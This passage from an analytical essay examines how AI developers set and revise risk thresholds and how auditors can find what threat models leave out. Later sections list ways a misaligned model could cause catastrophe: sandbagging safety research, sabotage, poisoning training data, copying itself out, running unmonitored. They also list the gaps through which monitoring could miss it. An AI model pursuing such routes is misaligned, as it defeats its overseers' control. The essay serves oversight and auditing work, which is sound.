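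Two days after the revision, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.8. Its report on tests of that model, *System Card* (2026), prints the old and new thresholds side by side and calls the change a clarification of what the company had always meant. On its policy updates page and in the changelog, Anthropic wrote that it had revised the threshold, which is more accurate. A company can clarify what it means by "significantly help", but replacing "far beyond" COVID-19 with "comparable to" COVID-19 changes the meaning.

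Anthropic also wrote that its past arguments for why a model had not crossed the old threshold would work for the new one. That is reassuring about models it had already cleared, but it matters more whether a model that falls short of the new threshold might have crossed the old one. The system card gives indirect evidence on this for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic judged to be weaker overall than Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model it had cleared under the old wording. If both judgments are right, Opus 4.8 would have passed under either wording, and Anthropic did not need the revision to release it.

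Both judgments leave room for doubt. Anthropic had cleared Mythos Preview because the model was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and deciding which hypotheses to pursue. Those are good reasons to think it couldn't replace a leading specialist, but weaker reasons to think it couldn't significantly help one. This suggests Anthropic's evaluators were already applying something like the new threshold in April. That supports the company's account of what it had always meant, but it also means nobody had applied the old wording as most people would read it.

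Anthropic ran only automated tests of Opus 4.8's ability to help with such weapons, because it expected the model to be no more dangerous than Mythos Preview. It held no sessions in which experts tried to get dangerous help, and no trials with human participants. Opus 4.8 scored lower than Mythos Preview on most of the tests and higher on two. Anthropic judged that neither higher score showed a material increase in danger, and thought one arose mainly because the grading script had wrongly marked Mythos Preview down. It also said it was uncertain how much the model might speed up weapons development by people who already have the expertise, which is the pathway the new threshold leaves out.

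The timing is weak evidence of bias, because people writing up a model's results have to read the threshold closely and are likely to notice then if it's badly worded. That makes a revision in the two days before a launch more likely than the roughly 5 per cent chance (2 ÷ 42) expected if a developer launched a model every six weeks and revised its policy on a random day. The change to the insider footnote is harder to explain this way, because it came just before Anthropic first applied the standard, which could happen only once.

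Anthropic could still release a model that crossed the new threshold. It says it would extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying pathways and warn policymakers about them. It recommends that the whole industry go further and adopt security that can resist well-resourced attackers, but it does not promise to do this by itself. The immediate effect of setting the threshold too high is therefore that these steps come too late. Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic had results from a stronger, unreleased model when it chose the new wording.

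### AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated research more often than any other threshold. In March 2025 it set two levels, the lower for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher and the higher for one that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. On 10 February 2026 it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but admitted that this possibility was getting harder to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like.

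Two weeks later, Anthropic (2026) replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which dropped the lower level and kept the higher one. The lower level had mainly required the company to explain how it was controlling the risk that its AI systems might pursue harmful goals of their own. Version 3.0 kept a similar requirement, even though the timing makes it look as if Anthropic abolished a test that it was about to fail. The requirement now applies to any AI system that people rely on heavily and that has access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act by itself and deceive. That threshold is probably easier to reach than automating a researcher's job. Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that the model was below the old level.

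Anthropic made the higher threshold more precise over the following months. In version 3.0, a model would cross it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI progresses twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In April Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is harder to meet because doubling the amount of research does not necessarily double progress.

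Doubling the rate of progress is also a bigger step than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement overall. A year at double the rate would bring two years of such progress, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

In July 2026, Anthropic ruled out another case in version 3.4. Suppose a measure of AI capability has been rising by 10 points a year. A chip shortage would now cut that to 5, but AI systems that help with the research double the rate, so the measure still rises by 10. Anthropic wouldn't count this doubling as crossing the threshold, because it compares the actual rate with the fastest sustained rate from before AI made a significant contribution. Progress would have to reach 20 points a year, so AI would have to quadruple the rate from 5.

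Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect the start of a process in which AI improves itself faster and faster. If other factors keep cancelling out what AI adds, Anthropic sees a strong argument for expecting the trend to continue as before. This reasoning is sensible for predicting a runaway acceleration but less so for deciding how well to guard the weights, because a thief with plenty of chips would get the full benefit of the model. Under Anthropic's policy, a model would also cross the threshold, even if progress is flat, if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

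### Persuasion

Developers can also drop whole categories of risk. In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion (a model's ability to change what people believe and do). In the revision of 15 April 2025, it tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It moved some other dangers to a list for further research, but removed persuasion from the framework entirely.

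OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models the next day. It planned to deal with persuasion through its rules on how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may well catch a propagandist who is already at work, but they don't measure how persuasive a new model is before launch, and they set no level at which OpenAI has to do more. Under the original framework, OpenAI had rated GPT-4o medium risk for persuasion and low risk in the other three categories, so the category it dropped was the one in which that model came closest to the limit.

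OpenAI has a reasonable argument for not setting a threshold for persuasion. It wanted its framework to focus on severe harms it could measure, and it is hard to estimate how many votes or how much money an AI model's arguments would shift, or when the damage would become catastrophic. Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for persuasion either. Its system card for Opus 4.8 includes tests of whether the model could run an influence campaign, but they appear among the tests for misuse, and no result would trigger stronger safeguards under the policy.

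Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. This shows that a developer can write a threshold for this risk, which weakens the argument that persuasion is too vague to include. But the addition will have little practical effect if only an extraordinarily manipulative model would reach the threshold, and outsiders can't easily check whether that is the case because the wording leaves so much to the company's judgment.

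Dropping a risk category can leave outsiders with less to examine than raising its threshold. After Anthropic rewrote its weapons threshold, its policy still required it to publish a risk analysis of any model significantly more capable than those it had already analysed, and critics could dispute the result. When OpenAI dropped persuasion, its framework stopped requiring any assessment of that risk, and outsiders can't tell whether any of its later models would have reached the old limit.

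### Which changes count as gerrymandering?

The insider footnote comes closest to gerrymandering. Anthropic excluded a pathway that it had good reason to think serious, since it had previously covered most of that pathway and planned defences against it. It is harder to tell whether people took the resulting claim to be broader than it was. Anthropic announced that ASL-3 was suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers, and most readers would think that this included a dishonest engineer. Even a critic who had studied the policy thought that it covered spies at Anthropic's suppliers, who may fall under the exclusion. On balance the change meets all three conditions of the definition, but the definition leaves out intent, so this doesn't show that Anthropic made the change in order to pass.

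The new weapons threshold meets the first two conditions but, for Opus 4.8, probably not the third. Anthropic misleadingly called the change a clarification, but it printed both versions and stated its uncertainty about people who already have expertise. The third condition would be met if somebody reported that a model had "not crossed the threshold for novel weapons" and the public took this to mean that the model could not significantly help anyone build one. People could easily make that mistake because the sentence meant roughly that until May 2026.

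On the present evidence, Anthropic's changes to its research threshold are not gerrymandering. Anthropic described the cases it was excluding, explained why, and moved the main duty from the abolished level to another threshold. DeepMind's change isn't gerrymandering either, because it added a pathway.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework counts as gerrymandering. OpenAI had treated persuasion as a serious risk for more than a year, but it removed the category openly, and its later safety claims under the framework cover only the categories it still tracks. The third condition depends on whether people who hear that a model has passed OpenAI's tests for severe risks think those tests cover manipulation. A survey could test this.

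## Why are narrow threat models chosen, and when is that justified?

Outsiders can rarely prove why an AI developer left a threat out, but researchers in other fields have measured how similar pressures affect people. Some of those people cheated for money, while others reached convenient or conflicting answers in good faith.

### What experiments in other fields have found

From 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose his certificate. But auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), which was less than it would usually cost to take the readings, and some auditors had apparently not taken them.

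*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. To change the auditors' incentives, the researchers picked about half the plants at random (233, according to 3ie, which helped fund the work), randomly assigned auditors to them, and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of the readings. An independent agency repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

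Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely put a reading below the legal limit, often only just below it, where it was unlikely to attract attention. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to do this. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the difference remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each one's work under the two systems. The new system had therefore changed how auditors behaved, not simply attracted more honest ones. The plants, especially the dirtiest ones, responded by polluting less.

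An AI developer that writes and runs its own tests has an even more direct interest in the result than an auditor who wants to keep a client. The Gujarat auditors falsified readings, but a developer can get a favourable result from a narrow threat model without reporting anything false. That may tempt people who would never make up a number, though this experiment can't show it. The remedy is also harder to copy, because a second agency can measure the same waste water, but nobody has a correct threat model to compare with the developer's. The experiment tested its four changes together, so separate payment alone might have achieved much less, and Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

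The state set the pollution limits in Gujarat, so the plants could influence only the readings. AI developers also set their own limits. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to this on principle. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that experts should measure a risk but that, in a democracy, society should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over both jobs. Their paper is mainly about military AI and rests on history instead of experiments, but it identifies a problem that honest auditors would not solve, because even perfect readings have to be compared with a limit that somebody has chosen.

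People can also reach the answer they want without noticing. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) shows how easily a researcher can "prove" something impossible by trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked. In one study, twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then gave their dates of birth. Those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, a statistically significant difference.

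They then measured the effect with 15,000 simulated samples in which there was nothing to find. A researcher who settles the analysis in advance should get a false positive, meaning a significant result produced by chance, 5 per cent of the time. Each freedom to choose afterwards raised that rate:

| What the researcher could choose after seeing the data | False positives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
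| Which of two outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add ten more observations to each group | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to take gender into account | 11.7% |
| Which of three conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

The last figure is larger than the sum of the four above it because each option for one choice can be combined with every option for the others. The number of possible threat models grows in the same way. With only two options for each of the seven parts described earlier, an evaluator can choose from 2^7, or 128, threat models.

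The 61 per cent figure doesn't carry over, because it describes a search through random noise, and a developer who drops a pathway on which the model failed needs no luck to get a better result. Simmons's imaginary researcher also sees every result before choosing, while evaluators usually write the threat model before the test. But evaluators often know how the previous model performed and can guess how the next one will. Simmons and colleagues blame ambiguity about the right choice and a wish for a particular answer, and both are present when an AI developer has to define "significant help" before a launch.

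Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, largely removed the second ingredient by using teams with no stake in the answer. They gave 29 teams, of 61 analysts in total, the same records of 2,053 footballers and 3,147 referees and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. Their estimates of a dark-skinned player's odds of a red card, relative to a light-skinned player's, ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds) to 2.93 (almost three times as high). The spread was not readily explained by the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs or the quality ratings they gave one another's analyses.

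When honest analysts can reach different results from the same data, bias is easier to commit and harder to prove. A football league that wanted a report without a significant finding could have hired any of nine honest teams, and someone who saw only that report couldn't infer that the league had sought out the result. Evaluators probably have even more choice when they write threat models, because they also decide what counts as harm. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* points out that the football teams all had to use red cards as their measure, and that nobody knows how far their results would have diverged if they had been free to pick another.

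### Deadlines, measurement and professional habit

The evidence for other pressures is weaker, and consists mostly of argument and what companies say about themselves. One such pressure is time, because a developer with a launch date will tend to study the pathways for which it has quick tests. When Anthropic explained its new policy in February 2026, it wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. Those tests could therefore no longer show that the risk was low, although they did not show that it was high either. The company had supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

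*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that competition makes this worse, because a company that cuts its testing to launch sooner puts pressure on the others to do the same. They may all end up testing less than they would like without any of them gaining a lead. That is plausible, but a shortage of time doesn't always lead to weaker safeguards. Anthropic says that where it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards.

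Evaluations also leave out some harms because nobody knows how to measure them. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, argues that people overlook harms that build up gradually, without a vivid catastrophe or a clearly harmful output. If a chatbot made a lonely user slightly more dependent on it every day, an evaluator who graded one answer at a time could pass every answer and would have no reason to think the test had missed anything.

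Evaluators with the same training are likely to overlook the same things, as the designers of cash machines did when they borrowed their threat model from the military. Silberzahn and colleagues note that researchers sometimes use a method because it is the one they know. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems, so the misuses they consider depend largely on what the people involved happen to think of. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) notes that the groups most exposed to harm are often underrepresented among developers, and that outside scrutiny, including by members of those groups, has revealed problems that developers missed.

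### The case for a narrow threat model

A narrow threat model is not a fault in itself. Calling a system safe means claiming that no attack will succeed, and random testing can hardly support that claim. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing a fault that occurs one time in a billion. An evaluator can do far better by deliberately searching for the worst case, but without limits on the attacker the search would never end, and no experiment could settle whether the claim is true.

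Limited resources can also justify a narrow threat model. Suppose an evaluator can run 3,000 independent trials. If she runs them all on one pathway and sees no failures, she can use the rule of three described earlier to say that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. If she divides them evenly among 30 pathways and again sees no failures, she can say only that each rate is below 3 per cent, which may be too imprecise to inform a decision. If one of the 30 is much more dangerous than the rest, she should concentrate on it and say so.

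A wide threat model also produces more false alarms. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 pathways, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model as dangerous. If the errors are independent, 64 per cent of harmless models (1 − 0.95^20) will fail at least one test. The evaluator could make each test harder to fail, but would then miss more dangerous models. False alarms matter because they can block useful systems. For example, if a developer disables a model's ability to find software flaws because attackers might use it, the people who repair those flaws lose it too.

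Some threats are somebody else's responsibility, as the nuclear industry argued about attacks with the heaviest weapons. Nobody expects a power company to own anti-aircraft missiles. Anthropic makes a similar argument about protecting a model's weights from the most capable governments. It cites a report in which RAND, a research institute, says security at that level is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. If a safety policy requires something impossible, the company will ignore or reinterpret it.

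Secrecy can be legitimate too, because criminals can use a published list of untested attacks to decide where to start. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a strict rule in computer security, defenders should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues allow some secrets, but generally only those that the defender can easily replace and that an attacker can't work out by probing the system. An encryption key meets both conditions. Because a weakness in a building meets neither, keeping it secret only gives the owner time to fix it.

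### Marginal risk

Marginal-risk reasoning, which counts only the risk that a system adds, is probably the most influential argument for narrowing a threat model. If a chatbot repeats facts about a virus that are already on Wikipedia, withholding the chatbot protects nobody. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* applies this idea to open models, whose weights anyone can download. It asks analysts to take six steps:

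1. Name the threat and the likely attackers.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Show what open models add.
5. Consider how easily the defences could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Six of the seven earlier studies that the paper checked had not completed these steps. The paper says that, on their own, those six studies don't show that open models had increased the risk, but it doesn't call them wrong.

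The best defence of this method is that it can also produce findings unfavourable to developers. In 2024, it showed a considerable added risk from non-consensual sexual images, because users could adapt an open model to depict a particular person, and others could then make such images without the skill that older software required. The paper judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. That judgment assumed that defenders would keep their lead in access to the best tools, so it should be rechecked as models improve.

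*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, calls assessing marginal risk generally sensible. Marginal risk is usually easier to measure than total risk, and it is what a developer can change. But according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available. It adds that a comparison on the day of release is not enough for an open model, since users can later retrain it and weaken its protections.

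The main objection is that every developer can make the same argument. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* compares AI developers to a laboratory so careless that it has a 1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic each month. Few people would excuse that laboratory just because others were equally careless.

In this example, however, marginal-risk reasoning would not excuse it either. If ten such laboratories each have an independent 1 per cent risk of causing a pandemic in a month, the chance of at least one pandemic is 9.6 per cent. Closing one laboratory would lower it to 8.6 per cent, so each adds nearly its full 1 percentage point. The argument becomes an excuse only when disaster is likely without the developer in question. One reply in the discussion of *marginal risk is bs* gives the example of three developers whose chances are each 80 per cent and independent. If these are chances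 of causing a catastrophe, the total is 99.2 per cent (1 − 0.2³), and it would still be 96 per cent if one developer stopped. Each can truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points. These contributions add up to only 9.6 points, so the other 89.6 points of the total risk are not included in any developer's figure.

With misuse, the problem arises at much lower levels of risk, because a criminal needs only one model. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models and neither filters dangerous requests. If only one added filters, criminals would use the other's model. Each company's marginal risk is therefore zero, even though filters on both models would remove the whole danger. Each calculation is correct as long as the other company does nothing, so neither has a reason to add filters first.

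Some developers' policies make this situation more likely. GovAI reports that several companies now allow themselves to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. That is reasonable if the competitor's model is just as capable, available to the same people and impossible to withdraw. If the competitor could still repair its filters, a company that drops its own filters removes much of the benefit of that repair.

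The right baseline therefore depends on who is deciding, as it does when a developer compares a model with the previous one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' policies do not consistently specify whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with one that already has the riskiest existing models. A developer could report both comparisons. For either of the unfiltered models above, it would report no added risk compared with today and a large added risk compared with 2023, and readers would see that the companies needed a common rule.

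### Five tests of a justified exclusion

An evaluator can defend leaving out a serious pathway if the exclusion meets these conditions:

1. She discloses it.
2. Her reason for it does not depend on the result.
3. She applies the same rule to pathways that would make the system look good.
4. Someone else demonstrably covers the pathway.
5. She words the conclusion no more widely than the scope.

Disclosing an exclusion is hardest when it would help an attacker. That can justify withholding the details, but it rarely justifies hiding that something was excluded. The nuclear regulator could not safely name the two weapons its commissioners had removed, but it could have announced that they had removed some plausible weapons and given the details to the police and the army. Anthropic plans something similar for its risk reports. It may redact the public version, for reasons that include public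 safety, but in certain circumstances outside reviewers will see all or nearly all of the text.

An auditor can check whether a reason depends on the result by asking whether the evaluator would still have left the pathway out if the system had done well on it. Gaikwad's decision to drop the copyright requests is a difficult case. The model's poor Yoruba was a sound reason to distrust the comparison between languages, and would have been just as sound if the model had behaved well in English. But Gaikwad discovered the problem by looking at the answers, and the decision removed failures. Simmons and colleagues' rule is that researchers who exclude data should also report the result with the data included. Readers can then see how much the exclusion mattered without having to judge the evaluator's motives.

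Applying the same rule to benefits as to risks shows whether evaluators are making exceptions for themselves. A developer may argue that its model adds little danger because rival models can already do the same things. By the same reasoning, the model also adds little benefit, because customers can already get the same help from rivals. A developer that counts only the added risk but all of the benefit is applying the rule inconsistently.

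However, a rule that is applied consistently can still skew the results. Suppose an evaluator excludes every test that a computer can't grade automatically, including some that the model would pass easily. Her rule also excludes tests for slow harms such as emotional dependence, and it may well remove more unfavorable results than favorable ones. Consistency is therefore necessary, but it doesn't show that the rule is a good one.

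A legal duty to cover a pathway doesn't establish that anyone actually covers it. Email providers do filter fraudulent messages, so a developer who leaves some of that work to them can point to a working defence. Stop NCII, a charity, coordinates the removal of sexual images across several large platforms, but people can still share them on small or anonymous ones, so this defence covers only part of the pathway. If RAND is right that nobody can yet protect model weights from the most capable governments, then no one covers that pathway. Anthropic may still be justified in not promising such protection, because a promise it can't keep would be worse, but it has to include the danger in any estimate of the total risk. No one needs to cover a negligible pathway, such as lava in a town without a volcano.

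An evaluator can satisfy the condition on wording by making a claim too narrow to be useful. A developer who claimed only that novices with little money would rarely succeed by one pathway would be honest, but the official deciding on the release also needs to know about everybody else. That is why the safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes the separate claim that the assistant can't cause the relevant harm in any other way. A developer who can't support that claim has to give up the broad conclusion and tell the official that the other pathways have not been ruled out.

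## How can an auditor find what a threat model leaves out?

An auditor can't judge whether an exclusion is justified until she knows about it, and the documents she receives may not mention the most important exclusions. She shouldn't expect to find them all. Gekker and colleagues think listing every threat model before testing starts is often unfeasible, and recommend refining the list as the work goes on. Six steps, taken in order, will still turn up many missing pathways and give a rough idea of how many remain.

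### Write the safety claim in one sentence

The auditor starts with the conclusion, because whether a pathway is missing depends on what is being claimed. In the earlier hospital example, the security firm reports a 0.4 per cent chance that outsiders will steal patient records over the internet this year, and the director tells the board that the records are safe from theft. The auditor should write down both claims and look for kinds of theft that would make the director's false, since the board will act on that one, though most of the problem disappears if the director withdraws it.

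She should also look up the definitions. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk from "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Misalignment here means, roughly, a model doing something a fully informed and reasonable person would clearly object to, which excludes honest mistakes. The newsletter writer thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, paraphrases "high-stakes" as contributing to one of the company's priority threat pathways. On that reading, even a perfect argument against high-stakes harm would not cover pathways that aren't on the list, and Anthropic needs a separate argument for those.

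### List pathways before reading the developer's list

The auditor then makes her own list before reading the developer's, since reading it first would tend to make her overlook the same things. She also needs a method, or she will write down whatever comes to mind.

One method is the attack tree, which Schneier popularised in 1999. The auditor puts the attacker's goal at the top and the different ways of reaching it underneath, then keeps breaking each of those down until the actions are simple enough to check. Branches are joined by "or" if they are alternatives and by "and" if the attacker needs them all.

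In the hospital example, the thief's goal is to obtain the patient records. He could copy them from the hospital's computers, get them from someone who is entitled to see them, or use a backup. To use a backup, he must both get the disk and decrypt it. Suppose he could get the disk by burglary or from the courier, and decrypt it by guessing the key, finding it on a note in the same box, or bribing someone who knows it. That makes 2 × 3 = 6 pathways through the backup alone. The tree also shows which defences matter most. Keeping the key somewhere else removes two of the six, and using a courier nobody can bribe or rob removes three.

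Attack trees are poor at finding accidents, because they start with someone who wants to do harm. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed, starts with the people and machines that are supposed to keep a system safe. It has four stages:

1. Name the losses to avoid and the dangerous states that could lead to them.
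2. Draw a diagram of who controls what, with the commands each controller gives and the feedback it receives.
3. For each command, ask whether harm could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.
4. Ask how each of those could happen, including through a controller's mistaken belief about the state of the system.

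At the hospital, a personnel manager tells the computer department to close the accounts of people who leave. She might forget a nurse who has left, close the account of one who is still treating patients, send the instruction a month late, or leave a temporary doctor's access open after his contract ends. In the fourth stage, the auditor could learn that she thinks accounts close automatically and that nobody sends her a list of the open ones. The auditor has then found a pathway, a former employee whose account still works, without having to imagine a thief.

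She can add to the list by asking what each of the seven parts of a threat model described earlier would include if it were wider. People with other backgrounds will also help. A ward nurse, for example, probably knows more than a security consultant about how staff share passwords on a busy night.

### Put both lists in one table

Only now does the auditor read the firm's list. She combines it with hers in a coverage table and gives each pathway one of four labels. Part of the hospital's table might look like this:

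| Pathway | On the firm's list? | On the auditor's list? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders exploit unpatched software | Yes | Yes | Tested |
| Outsiders intercept records in transit | Yes | No | Tested |
| A thief decrypts a stolen backup | Yes | Yes | Argued away: "the encryption is too strong" |
| An employee sells the records | Yes | Yes | Excluded openly: "a matter for the personnel department" |
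| Thieves come in through a supplier's connection | No | Yes | Not mentioned |
| A former employee's account still works | No | Yes | Not mentioned |

The auditor responds differently to each label. If the firm tested a pathway, she checks whether the test was sound. If the firm openly excluded one, such as employees selling records, she asks the personnel department whether it does anything about it. If the firm didn't mention a pathway, she has to ask why, because the firm may never have thought of it or may have thought the risk too small to mention.

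The auditor should read most carefully where the firm used an argument to dismiss a pathway, because readers can mistake an argument for a result. She should write down what the argument assumes. For example, "The encryption is too strong" assumes that the thief has to guess the key, but he doesn't have to in four of her six pathways.

Anthropic's August report relies heavily on arguments of this kind. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out how they fit together. Anthropic names eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. The model could do poor work on safety research, either by holding back effort generally or by sabotaging particular projects. It could hide flaws in code, or poison training data, to help future models. It could copy itself out of the company or run unnoticed inside it. Or it could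 undermine research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments. Anthropic then divides the total expected harm into three parts:

total = harm through the eight pathways + harm through any other pathway + harm from misalignment that someone engineered.

The first two parts concern only unintended misalignment. The second part is the coverage gap, and Anthropic deserves credit for including it in the sum, since most evaluators never mention theirs. But its argument that the gap is small, in a section headed "Threat modeling is sufficient", is weak. On the post's reading, the argument is that Anthropic's staff thought carefully and came up with these eight possibilities.

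Thezvi objects that ruling out eight listed pathways is evidence about unlisted ones only if nobody prepared for those eight in particular. Similarly, a student who answers eight exam questions she saw in advance hasn't shown she could answer a ninth. An auditor could test Anthropic's claim by asking a separate group to write its own list of pathways without seeing the eight.

Several of the arguments also assume that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, Anthropic's term for the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. The absence of any sign of serious misalignment is good evidence that there is none only if the models lack this ability. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims also fail if the models have it. The auditor should therefore add a column for what each argument depends on. Otherwise she may treat five arguments as independent reasons for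 confidence when one mistake would defeat them all.

### Estimate what both lists miss

Suppose the firm's full list has 20 pathways and the auditor's has 15, with 10 on both. Together they have found 25 (20 + 15 − 10). To estimate how many they have both missed, the auditor can borrow a method biologists use to count the fish in a lake. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back and later makes a second catch. The share of marked fish in the second catch is an estimate of the share of the whole population that she marked.

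Here, the firm had found 10 of the auditor's 15 pathways, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all the pathways that exist, its 20 are two-thirds of the total:

total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30.

That leaves five that nobody has found. The estimate is rough because the lists are so short. A standard formula for small samples gives a total of 29.5, with a standard error of about 3.4, so any total from 25 to about 36 is plausible.

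The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes that a pathway on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second, and some pathways are easier to think of than others. Suppose there are 40 pathways, 20 obvious and 20 obscure, and each list has an 80 per cent chance of including each obvious one and a 10 per cent chance of including each obscure one. On average, each list will have 18 entries (16 obvious and 2 obscure), and the two will share 13 (20 × 0.8² + 20 × 0.1²). The formula then gives 18 × 18 ÷ 13, or about 25. The two lists contain 23 different pathways between them, so the auditor would estimate that she is missing two, when she is missing 17.

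The calculation misses any kind of pathway that both authors overlook. Two security consultants who never think about abusive partners could produce identical lists, and the formula would then give an estimate of zero missing pathways.

Copying has a similar effect. If the auditor takes three pathways from the firm's list, her list grows to 18 and the overlap to 13. The estimated total falls from 30 to under 28, although nobody has found anything new.

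The estimate will be too high if the firm concentrates on computers and the auditor on people, because their lists will overlap very little. It also depends on how finely each author divides the pathways, so the two have to agree on that before they count. When the authors have similar training, as they usually do, the auditor should treat the estimate as a minimum. Even if five pathways are missing, they may matter less than a single missing pathway in another threat model, because the estimate doesn't measure how serious each one is.

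### Work backwards from a failure

An auditor can also begin with the failure and ask what must have happened for the safety claim to be false. Morio, Esiyok and colleagues (2022) did this in *Automated Security Analysis of Exposure Notification Systems (Full Version)* for the COVID-19 phone apps that warned people they had been near someone infectious. A false warning could send a healthy person into quarantine, and a large number of them could make an app useless, but most of the public argument about these apps had been about privacy.

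The phones broadcast short-lived identifiers over Bluetooth and recorded the ones they received. In ROBERT, the system behind France's official app, people who tested positive uploaded the identifiers their phones had *received*, and a central server determined whom to warn. In Germany's Corona-Warn-App, they uploaded the keys to the identifiers their phones had *sent*, and everyone else's phone checked for a match. The researchers also studied DP3T, an earlier European design similar to the German app but with a stricter option for checking uploads.

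They wanted to know when a warning could be trusted, and expressed this as "A implies B". A is the event that a phone warns its owner about a contact. B is the statement that the phone really had been near another phone whose owner the health authority had diagnosed as contagious at that time. They gave this to Tamarin, a program that tries to prove that a system has a property and can otherwise produce an attack that breaks it. When it produced an attack, they worked out the general pattern, called it P1, and asked the program to prove something weaker, "A implies B or P1". They carried on until it could prove

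A implies B or P1 or P2 or … or Pn.

In the researchers' model, an app's warning can be false only if somebody has carried out one of the n attacks, so if all n are impossible in practice, every warning is true.

The usual approach is to choose a "realistic" attacker first and then look for what that attacker can do. Morio and colleagues object that the literature too often treats attackers as realistic only when designers can stop them, which is the circular reasoning that Gutmann mocked. That reasoning would have excluded a break-in at ROBERT's central server from the start, because no technical change could prevent the harm.

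Their method produced 27 attack patterns across the three systems. One result concerns how many people a group of pranksters can alarm when one of them tests positive. Suppose five pranksters have met 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 people, with no overlap, and the one who met 20 tests positive. With DP3T, they can alarm only those 20 people. With the Corona-Warn-App, they can choose which member's contacts to alarm, so they can reach 100. With ROBERT, they can alarm everyone any of them met, which is 300 people. An auditor could not learn about these differences from a threat model that consists only of "the attacker can compromise phones".

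A list of attacks is also easier to use than a description of an attacker, because the people who run an app can more easily check whether a particular attack is possible than whether a description has missed anything.

But the list is complete only within the model, which has its own exclusions. The model assumes that the cryptography is unbreakable, although ROBERT shortens one of its authentication codes so much that an attacker would have a real chance of forging it. It also assumes that every phone's clock is right. It covers false warnings but not missed warnings or privacy breaches, and it is based on the apps' specifications, which the actual code may not match.

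Nobody can yet describe a large AI model precisely enough for a program like Tamarin to check it, but an auditor can reverse an argument without one. Anthropic argues that it would probably stop most kinds of harm from a misaligned model working inside the company. Such a model would have to try more than once, many of its attempts would happen where the company monitors, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then deal with the problem. It follows that if the harm does happen, at least one of these must be true:

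- the model succeeded in very few attempts;
- it acted where nobody was monitoring;
- the monitors missed every attempt;
- staff noticed but did not act effectively.

The auditor can investigate each of these separately, and for the second can start by asking which parts of the company's systems nobody monitors.

### Compare the list with what has gone wrong

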